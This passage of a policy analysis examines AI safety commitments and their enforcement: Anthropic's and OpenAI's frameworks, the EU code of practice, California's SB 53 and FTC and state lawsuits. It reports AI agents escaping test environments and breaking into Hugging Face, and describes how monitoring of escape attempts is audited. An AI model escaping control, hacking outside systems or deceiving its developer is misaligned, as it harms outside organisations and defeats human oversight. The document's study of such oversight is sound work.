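The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

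This exception is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI can use it only after a particular event and must announce that it is doing so, whereas Anthropic gave up the general promise before any such event. The exception's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, often without seeing them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A real failure is a good reason to revise a framework, and readers should be able to judge the new rules by whether they would have stopped those agents.

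The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four companies, including Google DeepMind, for weakening or dropping promises to pause. If four competitors all loosen similar promises, competitive pressure is a more likely cause than one company changing its views.

### Do promises weaken when they begin to cost something?

Critics of the February rewrite think people had relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it would not keep its word, but argues that breaking it makes future agreements harder, among companies and between companies and governments. In his second post on the rewrite, he finds "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He points out that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good.

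The dates give the critics considerable support. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests after missing the original one, excluded more insiders from its security standard days before it needed to meet that standard, and dropped the promise to pause while it was struggling to show that its models were below a threshold. In each case it loosened a rule that had begun to constrain it or soon would. Anthropic had good technical reasons for some of these changes, though a company under pressure can usually find some.

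Other revisions don't fit that pattern. Version 2.0 added the research threshold that later caused Anthropic a lot of trouble. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose its redactions. Anthropic also declared the research threshold met under its own narrower definition while preparing to sell shares to the public. That counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor, although a company in that position also has legal reasons not to hide a risk from investors.

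Developers have good reason to say that detailed rules become outdated. Anthropic decided that its 2023 threshold for models that replicate on their own described an ability that didn't need stricter safeguards, and it had to revise its definition of accelerated research repeatedly. But this argument can't justify dropping the promise to pause, because a rule against building a model without adequate safeguards doesn't mention any particular test or technology that could become outdated.

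The case for dropping the promise to pause therefore depends on competition. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It predicted that if it paused, less careful rivals would overtake it and its restraint would be futile. The prediction is reasonable, since several companies are close to the frontier and none can make the others stop. But Anthropic had never paused under the old promise, so it had not learned whether a pause by one leading company would bring in regulators or persuade rivals to follow.

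Anthropic has since argued for restraint that applies to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In November its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that AI development needed to slow down and the law should set speed limits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a much higher bar than in the first version of its policy, under which Anthropic would have stopped if its own safeguards were late.

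A company could remain free to update its tests but not to loosen a rule at the moment it applies. Anthropic could, for instance, let stricter rules take effect at once but make looser ones wait for the next Risk Report, with an outside reviewer's comments on the change. The trust could have a veto over any change that makes it easier to release a model already in training. Anthropic could still respond to competitors under either arrangement, but it would have to justify a looser rule before it needed one.

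## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic's board can loosen the company's safety policy without asking a regulator. But developers that offer their models in the European Union must also comply with the AI Act, a binding law. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025.

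The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow it face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than those that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could still find that a signatory that followed it had broken the Act.

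The safety chapter contains most of the provisions on research. It covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties, and warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

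### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta declined to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

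According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means". Meta, which did not sign, must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model the Act covers. It must also persuade the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, that its own methods are good enough. The White House and Seoul pledges placed no obligations on companies that refused to sign.

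Mistral signed the code even though it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires a company whose model is in scope to give the AI Office an unredacted framework. The company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have a framework that the public has never seen.

### Duties and hopes

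In the safety chapter, "Signatories will" introduces a duty that a company accepts by signing. The recitals, which explain the chapter's principles, contain softer language, and many of the measures include examples that companies need only consider.

| Subject | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated risk assessment | "continuously", "along the entire model lifecycle" | Duty |
| Evaluation | "at least state-of-the-art" | Duty |
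| Monitoring after release | "appropriate post-market monitoring" | Duty, with a choice of methods |
| Outside evaluation before release | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Duty, with two exceptions |
| Outside access after release | "adequate free access" | Duty, with one exception |
| Protection of evaluators | No "legal or technical retaliation" | Duty, if evaluators meet five conditions |
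| Joint studies with universities and others | "supporting the scientific study" of the model | Example of a monitoring method |
| Better safety methods | "advance the state of the art" | Hope |

Under continuous assessment, a company runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It carries out a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

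The code's standard for evaluation rises as the science improves. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. It also lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason to update a report on an existing model. A company that repeated its 2025 tests for years would therefore break its commitment once clearly better tests existed, though it could comply by adopting tests that others had invented.

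The code also sets no minimum budget for this work. It requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, compute and time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Senior management must oversee whether those responsible for managing risk are given "appropriate" people, money and compute. Unlike with the Seoul promise to invest, a supervisor can ask what the company spent.

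The duties concentrate on four dangers that every signatory must study:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

The White House commitments made discrimination and privacy research priorities, but the code lists them only as examples for companies to consider when looking for other systemic risks. A signatory must consider them but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of either kind.

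Advancing safety methods is only a hope because it appears in a recital, where signatories recognise that the chapter "should encourage" it. The same recital gives companies a practical incentive, since a more efficient method should count as an advance in the state of the art if they can show it is at least as safe. Research could therefore make compliance cheaper, which may motivate companies more than a general promise to do research.

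### Outside evaluators

Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators must test a model for systemic risks before release. The company can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the absence of evaluators to the AI Office.

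After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. A model about as safe as an earlier one is again exempt. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators but makes the choice itself, and "adequate" could mean very few. The access can be remote and doesn't include staff interviews or internal records, so an evaluator could learn much less than METR can inside Anthropic.

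Evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also promises not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not:

1. deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
2. deliberately misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
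3. deliberately endanger public safety;
4. use their findings to make threats;
5. ignore the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is an improvement for researchers who fear that a company will bury a bad result, but it applies to evaluators the company selects and may not cover those it turns away.

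### Changing a framework and changing the code

A signatory can update its framework without the AI Office's approval, but it must record how and why the text changed, with a version number and a date. It must also give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it, so the Office can compare the full texts instead of relying on the company's account of what changed. At least once a year after putting a model on the market, the signatory must assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any failures to follow it, with reasons.

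The code also limits what an update can change. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and this rule has no exception for cases where a competitor is careless. Anthropic therefore still has a commitment similar to the promise to pause that it removed from its own policy in February 2026. The code's version is weaker in one respect, because Anthropic writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them to the AI Office.

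The AI Office is responsible for revising the code. The lead drafters advised the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and to make emergency updates only in very rare cases. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently. Its discussions could matter a great deal, because terms such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" can be applied more strictly or loosely without any change to the text.

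### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without obtaining access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its models.

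On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

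The first requests for information went out later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one to developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

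In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

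In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model still being tested. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The answer matters for research because the code covers a model's whole life,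 including development. If the Act doesn't apply during development, the code's promises about that stage may be as hard to enforce as those made at Seoul.

Staffing is another constraint. The lead drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found projected staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

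### If a signatory shut out its evaluators

Suppose a signatory has given five outside groups access to its best model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. In January it closes all their accounts, citing cost and security. Neither reason appears among the exceptions. The company could limit who sees the less protected version, but it would still owe an adequate number of evaluators access unless the model was about as safe as an earlier one. The groups could alert the AI Office, which now has a complaint tool. The Commission would then probably proceed as follows:

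1. **Talk to the company.** The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". Many disputes could end here with the accounts reopened.
2. **Request information.** The Commission could ask who lost access, why, and what testing continues. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.
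3. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand all the access that employees have, or more, if the evaluation calls for it. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would track the testing.
4. **Request measures.** If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled, where necessary and appropriate.
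5. **Impose a fine.** The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

Restoring the five groups' access would be harder than this list suggests. Article 93 lets the European Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission would probably have to treat outside access as a way to reduce a risk it had found in its own evaluation. During a structured dialogue, the company could also offer to reopen access, and the Commission could make that offer binding if it addressed a systemic risk.

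A fine would also require a breach of the Act, and breaking the code does not automatically breach the Act. The company could argue that thorough internal testing is another way to comply. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, so the Commission would presumably reject that argument. The company could still use this defence until a court rules on it, and the evaluators may go without access for a long time while the Commission tests the model itself.

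## State law and consumer law as means of enforcement in the United States

The European Union wrote its code to help companies comply with an existing law. In the United States, companies mostly made promises first, and legislators later attached penalties to some of them. California now requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Consumer law also forbids companies to mislead their customers, including with claims about safety.

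### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

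| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of deployment |
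| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must then comply with what it wrote. A previously voluntary promise could therefore become a legal duty on 1 January 2026 if it was in the framework.

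SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their framework. It applies outside official documents too, so statements in a blog post or interview could violate it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

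"Catastrophic" here refers only to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as by helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. So a false statement about research on bias or privacy would usually fall outside the ban.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent of turnover. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, but employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger or a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The protection covers staff who assess or manage the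 risk of critical incidents, which probably includes many safety researchers. But a cut to a research budget would not normally be a breach they could report, unless the company had promised the budget in its framework or lied about it.

Legal enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can be sued for missing a safety research figure in its framework, but not for leaving research out of the framework. A company can also publish a cautious framework to comply with the law and keep its more ambitious promises on a separate web page. It can loosen a rule in the framework without official approval and publish the new text up to 30 days later.

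### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations.

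Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group reads the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, in case the model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. The system card describes the cyber safeguards as layers meant to disrupt "threat actors", so they guard against people misusing the model rather than against the model itself.

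OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Under OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, so it had an interest in a strict reading.

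Even if OpenAI was sincere, a court would have to decide what the framework required, because the good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework. The word "clarified" could also cause OpenAI legal trouble. If the new reading materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version and justify the change, and a passage in one model's safety report might not meet that requirement.

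OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It was relying on substitute tests while it worked on better ones. Until someone develops a good test, a company can say that a safeguard isn't required yet, and critics will struggle to prove otherwise. Neglecting research on evaluations therefore makes a framework harder to enforce.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced a penalty over the model since then. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself.

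### The gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed

The argument about autonomy became harder for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents worked on their own for days and broke into Hugging Face. Several experts thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about this. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading supported the experts but saw room for dispute, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used may not have been severe enough.

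Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, largely because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most types of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the agents caused none of these. One type requires no actual harm, only that a model deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that the break-in was an incident of this type, but it would be a difficult argument.

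However, the duty to follow the framework under SB 53 doesn't depend on harm. If the models had reached the Critical level and OpenAI had kept developing them without the promised safeguards, it could have broken the law even with no incident to report. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

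### When is a promise deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. Under the long-standing policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
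3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company can be liable for the false one. This matters for AI pledges because companies have often defended themselves with the narrowest reading of an ambiguous sentence.

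The statement "We prioritise safety research" is probably too vague to be deceptive. It doesn't specify how much research the company does or what the research takes priority over, so almost no fact could prove it false. Courts usually treat such boasts as puffery, general praise that reasonable customers don't rely on. The statement might become deceptive if the company had closed all its safety teams, since a reader would expect some research to exist. Most of the research clauses in the White House and Seoul pledges are about this vague.

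A promise such as "We will spend 20% of our compute on it" is riskier because it contains a figure, but it isn't deceptive merely because the company later fails to keep it. The FTC would have a much better case if the company had no plan to keep the promise when it made it, or kept repeating it after giving up. The company also couldn't safely rely on an unusual definition of "our compute" if reasonable readers took it to mean all of the company's compute. OpenAI has a better defence than most on this point because its 2023 pledge included the words "secured to date". Materiality would be harder to prove because few people choose a chatbot for its developer's alignment budget, though a bank might if the company's sales staff used the figure to win its business.

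The statement most open to legal challenge is "We tested this model before release." It describes a past event, so it can be checked against any dated test records the company has. Customers who use the model may well rely on it. The FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so tests run afterwards would not help. Even a literally true statement could mislead customers if the company had tested an earlier version, or had tested only the model's coding ability when customers assumed it had tested for dangers.

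Google said it had run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but the public had to wait about three weeks for any results. Nothing suggests that Google's statement was false, but the FTC, unlike journalists and members of parliament, could have demanded the records.

Deception law is therefore stronger when a company reports a completed test than when it promises continuing research. An omission can be deceptive if it makes the rest of a statement misleading, but the FTC has very little basis for a deception case against a company that makes no claims about its research.

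### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). An official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of the next day, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

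Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which relied partly on Axios. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Investigators can use the marketing materials and internal records to compare what a company claimed with what it did. The reported requests do not include research budgets, so investigators may never examine the companies' promises to do research.

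If the FTC finds deception in an ordinary case, it usually starts by obtaining an order rather than a fine, and the company faces civil penalties if it breaks the order. Such an order can last for many years and require regular outside assessments. It could turn a vague safety claim into a much more precise duty than the company had accepted. Whether this FTC would go that far is uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget thought was more concerned with American leadership than with regulation.

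### The states' own lawsuits

States also have consumer laws, and several have used them against OpenAI. Florida accused the company and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general filed another suit in October 2026. These cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users, which is much closer to ordinary consumer law than a pledge about research is.

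California's suit of 16 November 2026 goes further into how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

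This is a claim about what OpenAI was doing at the time, so a court can compare it with the company's logs. It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to take safety seriously. The state also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not confirmed attacks on outsiders.

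California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

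OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to technical and independent reports the company had published and safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point is a weak answer to a charge of deception, because a rival's similar failure doesn't make a company's own statements true. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

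The case could make companies less candid if they conclude that reporting their own failures only helps the state sue them. SB 53 partly protects against this by requiring certain reports and keeping them out of public records. But the break-in showed that many incidents fall outside its definitions.

### A promise made as part of a bargain

A company may also make a binding promise in return for something it wants. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding, and both set conditions. Under these conditions, the foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the corporation's directors must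 put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security.

The restructuring conditions OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general are harder to escape than a framework, because the attorneys general can object if OpenAI departs from them. The conditions determine who makes decisions about safety but don't specify how much research OpenAI must do. The attorneys general could also have asked for yearly figures on research. Officials have this leverage only when a company needs something from them, and most developers have no similar restructuring ahead.

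### Other states and the threat of federal override

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by California's SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California dropped that requirement and has since dealt with auditors separately in AB 1405.

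The biggest weakness of SB 53 is that outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework. Audits would help, but an audit of compliance with the framework can't reveal a breach of a promise the company left out of it.

Congress could override all these laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI and called for a uniform national policy. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opposed three federal attempts to block state rules, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney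 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. The case for a single national standard is reasonable, since developers sell the same model in every state and would otherwise face differing definitions and deadlines. California accepts this argument within its own borders, where SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject. The objection is to removing state rules without replacing them. SB 53 also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could weaken it in particular cases without new legislation. The effect of a federal law would depend largely on its wording. A law aimed at AI rules might leave general consumer law untouched, and California could then still sue over misleading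 claims.

### Does any statute require research?

SB 53 does not require safety research as such. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks under its framework and publish summaries of the results, which takes some research to do well. It must also describe how it incorporates industry best practices, but it does not have to improve on them. If no outside evaluator took part in testing a model, the developer can comply by reporting that none did.

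The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for legislators to prescribe the right measures now. It argues that the law should first produce evidence by letting companies choose their methods and having the government verify their claims. Some of the people who wrote it have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the incident reports. The argument is still a good reason not to dictate research topics, but it is a weaker reason not to make companies disclose how much research they do, since disclosure would add to the evidence without telling anyone what to study.

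New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same model of published frameworks. Only one passage of SB 53 is explicitly about promoting research, and it gives that task to the state. A consortium is to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research in the public interest and give more people access to computing power. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

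## The White House accord and other pledges of autumn 2026

The United States has no federal law like California's SB 53. The Trump administration instead asked AI companies to police themselves, and on 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump now calls artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence", so the accord isn't limited to systems smarter than people, as OpenAI defined the word in 2023.

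Two more pledges followed that autumn. Governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and a British charity published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. The Paris call comes closest to promising research, but only the White House accord has deadlines.

### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main passages of the accord. The companies agree to four "layers of controls and audits":

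1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
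4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The wording on hacking responds to that summer's escapes from test environments at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It says the controls are supposed to prevent break-ins, whatever the model's motive and whether or not they cause serious harm, so a company can't easily excuse another one.

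The auditor applies a much weaker test: whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so one that planned to monitor only a tenth of its agents, and did so reliably, could pass. The reported text also has no counterpart to the Seoul rule that a company must stop if it can't keep a risk below its threshold, so an auditor could find that every control works and still have no basis for objecting to the release of a dangerous model.

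### Research that the accord implies

The passages of the accord that the press has quoted or summarised contain no separate promise to do research. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 White House commitments, which had clauses on safety research and on societal risks. All six companies have also signed the Seoul pledge, in which they promised to "continually invest" in assessing and reducing risks, and the reported text does not release them from that promise.

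A developer would still have trouble complying with the accord without research. To monitor capabilities, it needs tests that keep up with its latest model. Monitoring alignment is harder, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

Checking the monitoring also takes repeated experiments. Suppose an auditor stages 100 attempts by an agent to leave its test environment, and the company's software catches all of them. Software that misses 3 percent of attempts would still catch 100 in a row about 5 percent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident only that the software misses no more than about 3 percent. If the company's agents then made 10,000 real attempts, 300 might go unnoticed. Real attempts may also be harder to spot than staged ones, and the next model may use a different method, so the auditor would have to design new tests and repeat the experiment.

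Fixing the cause of a problem, rather than just its symptoms, also takes research into that cause, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The reported text doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or the effects of AI on children or jobs, although the phrase "areas like" leaves the list of dangers open. The accord also has no equivalent of the "state-of-the-art" standard in the EU's code of practice, which rises over time, so a signatory could buy a monitoring product in 2026, keep it for years and say that its controls were still operating as intended.

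### The deadlines announced in December

The accord's one provision for raising the standard over time is that the companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The companies could use those meetings to turn a vague term such as "robust" into a list of tests, or they could produce general guidance that every participant already follows.

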